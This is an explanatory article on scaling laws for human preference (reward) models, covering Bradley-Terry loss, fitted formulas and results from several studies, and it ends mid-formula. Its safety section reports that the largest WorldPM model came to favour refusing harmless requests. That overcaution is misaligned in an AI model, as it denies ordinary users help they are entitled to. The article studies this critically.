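# Do human preference models follow scaling laws, and do objective and subjective preferences scale differently?

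## What is a preference model, and what would count as a scaling law?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Much of the literature calls it a reward model. Developers use the scores to train language models, or to choose among the answers those models produce, when nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good. People who cannot define a good summary, for example, can usually tell which of two summaries is better. A preference model is trained on many such judgements so that it can score answers nobody has judged yet.

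Language models have improved fairly regularly as developers gave them more text and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It is less clear whether preference models improve as regularly with more comparisons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 15 million comparisons from an internet forum. They saw clear improvement on questions with checkable answers, at least in their largest model, but no clear improvement on several tests of opinion. How to interpret that contrast depends on what the score is, what a scaling law claims, and who or what labelled the test questions.

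### From comparisons to a score

Preference models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer was preferred. The labels can come from paid annotators, website visitors, or other AI systems. Wang and colleagues took theirs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote answers up or down. They paired two answers to the same question and labeled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. Scores of two and one were enough to make a pair.

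To build a preference model, developers usually start from a trained language model, whose last layer gives a probability to every possible next word. They replace that layer with a linear one that computes a single score, r, as a weighted sum of the network's internal values at the end of the answer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described this design, and the experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still use it. Computing the score takes one pass through the network (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026), whereas writing an answer takes roughly one pass per word.

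A score is not yet a prediction about a choice. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large gap gives a probability near 1 or 0. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Askell and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to their language models with the same loss they used for preference models, and on that scale a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

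Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded preference. If the model scores answer A 1 point above answer B, its probability that A is preferred is sigmoid(1) = 0.731. The loss on that pair is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the recorded preference is A, and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if it is B. A model that scored every answer the same would have a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 on every pair, so 0.693 is the baseline for pure guessing.

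The loss depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction. Suppose a model agrees with the label on 73.1% of pairs, a share called its static accuracy. If its gap is always 1 point, its average loss is 0.582, the lowest a constant gap can give at that accuracy. If its gap is always 3 points, it ranks the same pairs correctly, but the loss on each mistake is 3.05 and the average loss rises to 0.855, worse than guessing. A rising loss curve can therefore mean that a model orders answers worse, or only that it has become more confident than its accuracy justifies.

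The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104, so a score of 5 has no meaning alone, and scores from two separately trained models are not comparable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and denies that it implies human values are literally one number. The approximation has at least two limits. Giving each answer one score forces a consistent ranking, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, but majority preferences in a group can violate that rule. A single score also cannot represent two opposed tastes. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, and the model has no information about which kind of rater is judging, its best prediction is a 50% chance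 for each answer.

### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the scores guide further training of the policy, the model that writes the answers. Wang and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the preference model scores them. The method subtracts the group's average score from each score, divides by the spread, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Subtracting the average also cancels any constant added to every score, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves undetermined. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

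Best-of-N selection needs no further training of the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues tested their models this way, drawing 256 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest, so the overconfident model from the example above would pick the same answers as its less confident counterpart.

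Adding candidates doesn't always improve the chosen answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) plots the true correctness of the chosen answer as the number of candidates, N, grows to 32. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a correct answer, but also that they include a wrong answer that the preference model scores highly.

### The scaling formula

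A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or computation. The form most researchers now use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

For preference models the symbols read as follows.

- L is the average Bradley-Terry loss on test pairs.
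- N is the number of parameters (and has nothing to do with the N of best-of-N).
- D is the amount of training data, here the number of preference pairs. Hoffmann and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments that language models read.
- A and a describe the loss due to limited model size: A sets how large this term is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for limited data. With b = 0.5, four times as many pairs halve this term.
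- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.

Hoffmann and colleagues identified E with the entropy of natural text, which is how unpredictable the next word is even for an ideal reader. The counterpart in preference data is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the prompt and both answers are known, for example because raters disagree. However, a fitted E is not a pure measurement of noise in the data, because it can change with the type of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines E as the entropy of the process that generates the data, a bound no model can beat, but reports a higher E for diffusion language models (which fill in a text in no fixed order) than for ordinary ones.

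The constant E determines the curve's shape on a log-log plot of loss against data. Suppose the model is so large that the size term vanishes, which leaves L = E + B/D^b. If E is zero, then log L = log B − b log D, which is a straight line with slope −b, and every tenfold increase in data cuts the loss by the same percentage. If E is positive, the curve falls at first and then flattens as L approaches E. The table illustrates the size of this effect using invented values, B = 0.6 and b = 0.25.

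| Training pairs | Loss if E = 0 | Loss if E = 0.5 | Apparent exponent if E = 0.5, measured from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.190 | 0.690 | – |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.560 | 0.045 |
| 1 million | 0.019 | 0.519 | 0.017 |
| 100 million | 0.006 | 0.506 | 0.005 |

The true exponent is 0.25 in every row, so the learnable part of the loss keeps falling at the same rate. Somebody who drew a straight line through the third column would miss this and conclude that data hardly helps. The formulas fitted in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) ran this risk because they have no constant term. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that leaving the constant out can easily make an exponent look less than half its real size. One remedy is to subtract the estimated E and plot the remainder, which *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal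 Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) calls the reducible loss. The line is then straight again if the estimate of E is right.

A curve can also flatten because the model is too small. Most experiments fix the model and add data, so the size term A/N^a is constant, like E, and the curve levels off at E + A/N^a. This can happen even when the labels are perfectly clean. Telling whether the labels or the model caused the plateau requires training a larger model on the same pairs.

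### Three claims that often run together

"Preference models follow a scaling law" can mean that loss falls as scale grows, that it falls along a particular curve, or that the curve predicts the loss of runs nobody has done yet. These claims need quite different evidence.

For a falling loss, a handful of training runs will do, as long as the decline exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

To show that losses follow a power law, researchers need to compare it with other curves. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted both a power law and an exponential decay to their losses. For loss against data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. Few papers make such comparisons. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found 45 that quantified a law, but only 28 that described how they fitted the curve. Where papers gave the number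 of data points behind a fit, it was mostly under 50. The two-variable formula has five unknown constants, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) stresses that estimating them takes good runs across a broad range of both model sizes and data sizes. Wang and colleagues report three model sizes. A curve in N with three free constants (a floor, a coefficient and an exponent) can usually pass through three falling points exactly, so there are no points left to test its shape. Barkeshli and colleagues would drop the two-variable formula altogether, since it often fitted much worse than other regression methods in their experiments.

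A good fit does not establish that a curve can forecast, which is the claim that would matter most to somebody about to pay for ten times as many comparisons. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed a set of artificial training results on which two curves fit almost equally well, both within 1% of the best possible fitting error. When extended to 300 times the largest training run, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the predicted computation needed to reach the same loss. On four published sets of real language-model runs, curves that fit at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146. Imperfect fitting software causes some of that spread, but the artificial example shows that better software would not remove all of it.

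The most convincing test of a scaling law is to predict the result of a larger training run and then do the run. Hoffmann and colleagues came close to this. Their fits implied that the computation used to train Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, would have produced a better model if it had been used to train one a quarter of the size on four times the text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This confirmed their advice on how to divide computation between model size and training text, which is a weaker test than matching a predicted loss. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude one can safely extrapolate with a scaling law.

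### Where the test labels come from

Most of the argument about preference models depends on the contrast between objective and subjective test sets. These sets differ in where their labels come from. The names are a little misleading because they suggest a difference in topic, such as mathematics versus poetry.

In an objective test set, the label depends on which answer is correct. Frick and colleagues built such sets from five existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. They had four language models write 32 answers to each question and ran the benchmark's own checker on every answer, which might run a program's tests or compare the answer with a known result. They discarded questions that were almost always or almost never answered correctly, then paired right answers with wrong ones. They call the right answer "preferred"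 because they explicitly assume that expert humans would always choose it.

In a subjective test set, people or an AI judge decide which answer is better, with no external check. The same benchmark includes 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. 6,120 people voted on these pairs. Wang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled under written guidelines, and the helpfulness part of a benchmark called RMB, where the language model GPT-4 did most of the labelling and people verified it. The subjective category therefore combines very different kinds of judges.

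An adversarial test set contains pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately written or chosen to look good despite a flaw. One of the sets in *WorldPM* contains chatbot answers with inserted factual errors. Another, OffsetBias, contains well-written answers that stray off topic or contain mistakes. The label usually comes from how the pair was made, since whoever planted the flaw knows which answer has it.

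A subjective set can include many questions with right answers. Of the 16,038 Chatbot Arena pairs, 2,564 (about 16%) have mathematics prompts. Wang and colleagues reproduce a pair with a prompt to prove or disprove that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The statement is false, since a = 2, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 9 give sums of 5 and 13, and 5 does not divide 13. One answer gave this counterexample, and the other gave a bogus proof that the statement is true. The voter chose the bogus proof, but the preference model scored it at −1.84 and the correct answer at 0.76.

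The formula gives a loss of 2.67 for that pair, nearly four times the loss from guessing. If a checker had supplied the label, the same scores would have given a loss of 0.07. Wang and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate questionable labels, so it doesn't show how common such votes are. But it does show that a poor result on a subjective set doesn't necessarily mean the model misjudged a matter of taste.

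### The same people, or different people

The source of the test pairs matters about as much as the labels. Researchers can test a preference model on new pairs from the same population as its training data or on pairs from a different one.

Askell and colleagues mostly did the former in their main comparisons. For one experiment they took summaries that trained workers had ranked, shuffled them, trained on 64,000 pairs and tested on another 29,000. This is in-distribution testing, and it measures how well a model can learn the judgements of a given group. Wang and colleagues trained on StackExchange votes and then tested on Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings and the rest, with no further training in between. That is a test of transfer. The result depends on how well the model learned the forum's judgements and also on how far those judgements match the ones in the test. (Askell and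 colleagues studied a milder kind of transfer as well, in which a model trained on forum data gets some additional training on the target data before the test.)

Under transfer, the scaling formula can fail because the training and test raters have different preferences, which is a separate problem from model size or noisy labels. Suppose that for some type of pair, 80% of forum users prefer answer A, but only 40% of the test raters do. An untrained model that gives A a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 with the test raters. Partway through training on forum data, it gives A a probability of 0.6, and its test loss rises to 0.754. Once it has learned the forum's preferences perfectly and gives A a probability of 0.8, its test loss is 1.055. Its loss on held-out forum pairs would have fallen throughout. More forum data can't fix this, because the model is already learning the forum's preferences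 correctly.

Any source of labels can be combined with any choice of population. An in-distribution test can use code labeled by whether it passes its tests, as in one of the experiments by Askell and colleagues, or summaries ranked by humans. In *WorldPM*, all the benchmark results come from transfer, and the trend was missing on the subjective sets. A flat curve there could come from raters who disagree with one another, or from raters who agree with one another but have different preferences from StackExchange users.

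## What did the first scaling experiments find?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes an early measurement of how preference models improve with scale. The OpenAI researchers wanted a language model to write better summaries of Reddit posts. They called this task subjective because they thought it was difficult to measure a summary's quality without human judgement. They hired labelers to choose the better of two short summaries, and gave them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions to make their choices more consistent. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

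The team trained seven preference models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. If these are percentage points, the eightfold increase in data added a little over 3 points and the 80-fold increase in model size added about 11. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the comparisons, was nearly as accurate as a single human.

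The larger models also did better on news summaries, which played no part in training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with the labelers on 62.4% of pairs, and one with 6.7 billion agreed on 66.5%. Two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The judgments still came from labelers whom the project had trained, so the results are little evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of people with different tastes.

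Even the 6.7-billion-parameter model had at least one flaw, a bias toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. The model rated the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model rated it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

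### Comparisons against imitation

A year later, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model learns more from comparisons than from good examples. To learn from examples, they used imitation learning, which trains a language model on the better answer alone and then ranks new answers by the probability the model assigns them, averaged per token. They ran both methods on seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and on nine datasets, which they divided into two types.

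- Ranked datasets have answers that lie on a scale of quality. The three examples were human-ranked summaries, a test of which continuation of an event is most sensible, and a test of which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.
- Binary datasets have only two possible labels. The six examples included Python code that passes or fails its tests and four sets of moral questions, such as whether an action is acceptable.

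Preference modelling did much better than imitation on the ranked datasets, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On the binary datasets, the two methods performed and scaled about equally. Askell and colleagues found this fairly intuitive, because a developer who uses imitation on ranked answers must either discard all but the best or train the model to copy mediocre ones. This problem mostly disappears when answers either pass or fail, since any passing answer is good to copy.

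The result for code may be partly because imitation started from a high level, as the models had already read a great deal of Python before the experiment began. Askell and colleagues contrast this with another group's experiments on mathematics, which used only thousands of training problems. In those experiments, a model that separates right from wrong solutions had a clearer advantage over imitation as data grew.

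These experiments compare preference modelling with imitation, so they don't show that preference models learn ranked judgements faster than binary ones. The split between ranked and binary datasets also doesn't match the split between subjective and objective ones, because the moral questions are binary but their labels are human judgements. The summaries have the most clearly subjective labels of the nine datasets, and preference modelling beat imitation on them by a wide margin.

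The test losses from the same project are more direct evidence about scaling. Larger models reached a lower Bradley-Terry loss on every dataset. On some datasets, the loss followed a power law in model size fairly closely, but Askell and colleagues often saw large deviations, including curves that steepened at around 100 million parameters.

### Borrowing from forum votes

Human comparisons are expensive, and a project may have only a few thousand. Askell and colleagues therefore added a stage called preference model pre-training. After the usual training on text, the model learns from millions of cheap comparisons found online, and only then from the small set that the developer cares about. The cheap comparisons came from three places:

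- 5.8 million pairs of StackExchange answers with different vote scores
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments with different numbers of upvotes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, with the repaired version counted as better

With only 500 pairs from the final task, the extra stage significantly improved average accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters, but smaller models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The average covered summaries, event continuations and moral questions, none of which closely resemble StackExchange threads.

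The forum data worked better after the researchers removed most of the ranking from it. They replaced each ranked pair with two new ones. If answer A had beaten answer B, the first new pair trained the model to score A labelled "good" above A labelled "bad", and the second trained it to score B labelled "bad" above B labelled "good". Pre-training on the new pairs instead of the original ones raised accuracy on the final tasks by about 5% with 500 pairs and 2% with 5,000.

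Their explanation was that a model that has learned one community's full ranking must unlearn parts of it to match another's. To test this, they put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and pre-trained models on scrambled versions of that order, made with between 10 and 640 random swaps. Then they trained the models on the original order. Models pre-trained on more heavily scrambled versions needed more examples to learn the original order, and past a certain point pre-training was worse than none. Real preferences are messier than an ordered list, but the experiment shows how data from the wrong population can hurt a model even when its labels contain no noise.

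Training on the forum comparisons alone helped when there were few labels from the final task, but with more labels, the model did worse than one that had skipped this stage. Askell and colleagues suspected that the model was learning trivial cues, such as length. They solved the problem by also training the model to predict the text of the better answer, and did this in their main experiments.

On held-out forum pairs, loss generally fell as models grew, but the 52-billion-parameter model did not fit the trend. The researchers did not know why, but suggested too little data, unpredictable votes or poorly chosen training settings. In the scaling formula, too little data would correspond to the data term and unpredictable votes to the irreducible loss, and a single run at that size could not separate them.

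### A formula for helpfulness

In 2022 the same company published a fitted formula. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, paid crowdworkers to hold conversations with language models and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The workers mostly used their own idea of what "helpful" means. On the resulting data, the accuracy of preference models roughly followed

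accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of preference pairs. Both logarithms are zero for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 pairs, so the formula predicts 72% accuracy there. Every doubling of D then adds the same amount, wherever it starts.

That amount depends on the base of the logarithm, which Bai and colleagues do not state. Natural logarithms are the usual convention in machine learning, and with them the gain from doubling the data is 1.0 point, close to the 1.1 that Stiennon and colleagues measured. Base-10 logarithms would make every gain 2.3 times smaller.

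| Change | Gain in accuracy, natural logarithm | Gain in accuracy, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many pairs | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Ten times as many pairs | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Twice as many parameters | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Ten times as many parameters | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |

Whatever the base of the logarithm, doubling the number of pairs has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by about 4.4. In the summarisation experiments, by contrast, doubling the model size helped more than doubling the data. The two projects differed in task, range of sizes and training (only the 2022 models had the forum stage), so neither trade-off between data and model size seems to be universal.

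The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because a logarithm grows without limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With natural logarithms and 100 billion parameters, it predicts 80% accuracy at about 17 million pairs and 100% at about 10 trillion. Accuracy would have to level off long before that, since even an ideal model could not predict some labels, but the formula does not estimate at what accuracy this would happen. A straight line in log D can still describe a short stretch of a curve that later levels off, and 80,000 pairs are too few to show where the levelling off begins.

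The evidence about data is also less direct than separate experiments would provide. Bai and colleagues made one pass through the data and measured accuracy during training, treating each measurement point as if it were the end of a smaller run.

The crowdworkers' labels were clearly subjective. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the test comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Models still predicted the crowdworkers' labels better as data and parameters increased, so the result is relevant to subjective preferences. However, the test was in-distribution, because the training and test pairs came from the same workers.

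### Where the trend became irregular

Bai and colleagues collected a second dataset by red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of two replies as worse. Preference models followed a steadier scaling trend when trained on helpfulness or red-teaming data alone than on a mixture. The two datasets often reward opposite behaviour. For example, a refusal is usually the worse reply to a request for help but the safer reply to a request for a bank robbery plan. Models trained on only one dataset scored far below chance on the other, which means they had learned a real pattern from the first that gave wrong answers on the second.

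A model trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data has to identify the kind of request before it can score the reply. Larger models were better at this. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the red-teaming data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for the one with 52 billion. On mixed data, extra parameters therefore help a model both judge replies more finely and confuse the tasks less, and there is no reason for these two benefits to grow at the same rate.

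The other exception appeared when Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the 2020 dataset of Reddit summaries. They found a sharp change somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, too abrupt for a simple formula to fit. They guessed that it might be related to the size of the model that generated the summaries, about 6 billion parameters. Perhaps a much smaller model cannot distinguish a larger model's better summaries from its worse ones, but they did not test this idea.

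Forum pre-training could also have contributed to the jump, because it had helped only models above about 1 billion parameters. That explanation is weaker, since the benefit was already shrinking at 5,000 pairs and the summary dataset has more than 60,000. The jump makes the earlier figure of 1.8% per doubling of model size harder to interpret. The 2020 models ran from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, a range that includes the jump, so 1.8% may be the average of a steep section and flatter ones.

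A third complication is that the test can get harder. Bai and colleagues gathered comparisons in stages, using better language models each time. One preference model, trained on all the helpfulness and red-teaming data, scored 74% on test pairs from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Good answers are harder to tell apart than bad ones, so if a developer keeps refreshing the test pairs, accuracy could stay flat even as the preference model improves.

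### More than a million comparisons

Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger collection. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. The first of 14 weekly batches had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Together they had 1,418,091, which is 255 times the first batch, or eight doublings. Meta trained preference models of different sizes as the collection grew. Larger models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when all the data had been used. The report does not fit a formula to these results.

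Meta trained separate models for helpfulness and safety to avoid the conflict found in Anthropic's mixed data. Their final accuracies on Meta's own test pairs were 63.2% and 64.5%, lower than the 72% in the 2022 formula, even though Meta had over ten times as much data. Much of the difference is probably because Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons where the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, while Meta kept them.

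| How much better the annotator found the chosen answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The share of pairs in the bottom row rose sharply from batch to batch as Meta's chat models improved. Since the test set took 1,000 pairs from every batch, it included many choices that the annotators themselves had found close to arbitrary. The preference models' continued improvement on this test set is good evidence that subjective judgements remain learnable at this scale. *Llama 2* also claims that, other things being equal, a better preference model translates directly into a better chat model, but work on over-optimisation by Gao and colleagues complicates this assumption.

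Meta also tested preference models that other groups had built. SteamSHP-XL, released alongside a Stanford dataset of human preferences, matched 75.7% of the labels in that dataset but only 52.8% of Meta's helpfulness labels, barely better than chance. Some of the drop reflects how difficult Meta's pairs were, but not all of it, because Meta's own model matched 63.2% of the labels on the same pairs. Differences in model size may also have contributed. Meta added public datasets, including about a million StackExchange pairs, to its own training data and saw no loss of accuracy.

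All the scaling curves up to this point came from in-distribution tests. In 2025, *WorldPM* measured transfer instead, using about ten times as many comparisons as Meta had collected.

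## What did training on 15 million forum comparisons show?

Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, published *WorldPM* (World Preference Modeling) in May 2025. They wanted a single model of what people in general prefer. They claim that preference modelling follows scaling laws similar to those of language modelling, but only on some kinds of test.

### Three training runs

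The experiment used three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each had one training run, a single pass through about 15 million StackExchange pairs (roughly 30 billion tokens) in 1,536 steps of about 10,000 pairs. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, was the same for all three models and stayed constant after a warm-up.

The points on the published curves are snapshots from these runs. Many projects lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which gives a final improvement that mid-run snapshots lack. These runs kept the rate constant, so their snapshots are fairly comparable. But snapshots from the same run are not independent, and with one run per size, nobody can tell how much the curves would change if the runs were repeated.

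Wang and colleagues chose large batches because they gave better results in a trial with the 7-billion-parameter model. That trial fixed the number of steps at 256, so a run with batches of 40,000 saw 16 times as many pairs as one with batches of 2,500. The extra data could explain the whole benefit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, gives some support to that explanation. It reports that switching from batches of 256 to batches of 10,240, with a new learning rate, sped up convergence but had a negligible impact on performance.

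Wang and colleagues say they keep to the binary approach of Askell and colleagues, with its "good" and "bad" labels, but the training they describe compares two answers by their votes. If that description is complete, they used the ranked version, which had transferred less well in earlier work.

### The test sets

The main results cover 12 test sets.

| Type | Test set | What separates the better answer from the worse one |
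|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | RM-Bench chat | The worse answer contains an inserted factual error |
| Adversarial | OffsetBias | The worse answer reads well but is off topic or wrong |
| Adversarial | LLMBar | The worse answer has a subtle flaw designed to mislead a judge |
| Objective | MBPP-Plus | Correct code for short programming tasks |
| Objective | HumanEvalPack | Correct code for another set of programming tasks |
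| Objective | MATH | The correct result of a mathematics problem |
| Objective | MMLU-Pro | The correct option in exam questions on many subjects |
| Objective | GPQA | The correct option in graduate-level science questions |
| Objective | IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check |
| Subjective | Chatbot Arena | The vote of a website visitor |
| Subjective | HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness ratings from trained annotators |
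| Subjective | RMB helpfulness | GPT-4's judgement, which people then verified |

Wang and colleagues altered several of these benchmarks, so their results do not match the public leaderboards. They left out the RM-Bench answers that had been rewritten in other styles and the RMB comparisons with more than two answers.

They also removed Claude 3 Haiku's answers from MBPP-Plus, which contains answers from four language models. Their results on this set had fluctuated strangely, and they traced the problem to Haiku, whose correct answers tended to be shorter. The correlation between length and correctness was −0.619 for Haiku, and between −0.133 and 0.047 for the other three models.

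Removing data after seeing odd results is risky, especially here, because MBPP-Plus is one of only two objective sets on which they report progress for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the removal probably made their claim harder to support. Their models strongly favored long answers early in training and less so later, so with Haiku's answers included, the loss would probably have started higher and fallen further.

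### Where the loss fell

On the three adversarial sets, the loss fell with more data at every model size. Accuracy reached about 90% on RM-Bench chat and OffsetBias. Wang and colleagues conclude that preference models' known tendency to favor polished but faulty answers may come from too little training data. But the evidence covers only flaws planted in advance, and a policy in training can find others.

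One of these sets, RM-Bench chat, is also small. Its reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/258, which suggests that it has 258 pairs. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 258 independent pairs is about 2.5 percentage points. Differences between snapshots are less noisy because every snapshot is tested on the same pairs, but small changes in the curve still mean little.

Results on the six objective sets depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not generalise to any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, but its loss rose on harder sets such as HumanEvalPack and GPQA. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

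A scaling law could describe only the cases where the loss fell, because the data term in the usual formula always shrinks as data increases. Three models and 12 test sets give 36 curves, and Wang and colleagues specifically describe 17 of them as falling.

On the subjective sets, the loss levelled off early or rose at every model size. The 72-billion model's results stopped improving at around 3 million pairs, a fifth of the data. The 7-billion and 72-billion models performed similarly, but the 1.5-billion model performed quite differently from both. One subjective measure kept improving for longer. When Wang and colleagues used the preference models to select answers, an AI judge's scores for those answers on the Arena Hard benchmark kept rising until about 10 million pairs.

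The models also kept getting better at predicting the forum's own votes. No pair appeared twice in training, so the training loss measures how well the model predicts unseen pairs, and it fell throughout. Accuracy on held-out forum pairs rose with both data and model size. StackExchange votes are subjective labels too, since they cannot be checked against anything external. The flat curves are therefore poor evidence that subjective judgements cannot be learned at scale. They show that learning more about one group's judgements stopped helping to predict those of three other groups.

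The appendices of *WorldPM* report results that make the contrast look smaller, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model. Between 800,000 and 2 million StackExchange training pairs, its accuracy rose from 62.8% to 63.1% on Chatbot Arena votes, and from 62.1% to 63.2% on average across the five objective sets built by Frick and colleagues. Each figure comes from a single run, so even the 1.1-point gain on correctness could be partly luck.

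### Safety

Wang and colleagues reported their safety results in an appendix for lack of space. The pattern in those results does not match any of their three categories.

On the safety part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept falling. The two larger models improved and then levelled off above 90% accuracy, which leaves little room for further progress. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, the pattern was the reverse of that on the objective sets. The smallest model improved with more data, the 7-billion model levelled off, and the 72-billion model got worse.

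RM-Bench gives a clue to the reason, because it separates requests that really are harmful from requests that only look harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. On the harmful requests, the loss fell and then levelled off. On the harmless ones it rose late in training, as the models increasingly favoured refusing them. (The appendix attaches the benchmark's "response" label to the harmful requests, but the rest of the discussion suggests that it belongs to the harmless ones.)

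Accuracy on most of the safety sets also fell in the later stages, so overconfidence alone can't explain the rising loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's caution may be partly justified, because an answer about weapons in a game might contain knowledge that applies to real ones. That may be true of some prompts, but the benchmark counts the caution as an error, and a developer who used the model's scores to train a chatbot would risk making it refuse ordinary users' requests.

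The largest model moved towards favouring refusals too much, and the safety results don't explain why. This is surprising because StackExchange users vote for helpful answers, which might be expected to make a forum-trained model favour refusals too little, like the models that Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness alone.

### The drop at 12.6 million pairs

The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly late in its run, at about 12.6 million pairs. The gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the parameters, spiked at the same moment and then subsided. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and infer that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

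The drop near 12.6 million pairs appears in one run of one model, and it may have a more ordinary cause. The later pairs may have been easier to predict, or training may have been briefly unstable. A second run with the pairs in a different order would help distinguish these explanations. If the drop moved with particular pairs, the data caused it, and if it stayed near 12.6 million, the model's own progress would be a better explanation.

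The other results give little support to the idea of a sudden gain in generality. The drop came after the model had trained on more than four fifths of the data. By then the subjective results had been flat for millions of pairs, and the Arena Hard scores had stopped improving at around 10 million. A better general representation of preferences should have changed at least some of these results.

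### Curves without a formula

Wang and colleagues report that many of their test losses follow a power law, but they publish only the curves, without an exponent, an estimate of the irreducible loss or a measure of how well a power law fits. They describe the training loss as falling logarithmically, which is a different formula. Without fitted values, readers can't predict the test loss for 150 million pairs.

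Other projects have reported more about how well scaling formulas fit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* compares several formulas on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tests whether the differences in fit are statistically significant. However, its labels come from a gold evaluator, and its largest model has 4 billion parameters.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did fit a power law. Some of them also belong to Fudan University. Their method, POLAR, replaces forum votes with a task that needs no human labels. The model sees a prompt with two answers from the same language model and one from a different language model, and it learns to score the matching pair higher than the mismatched one. They trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters and obtained

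L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

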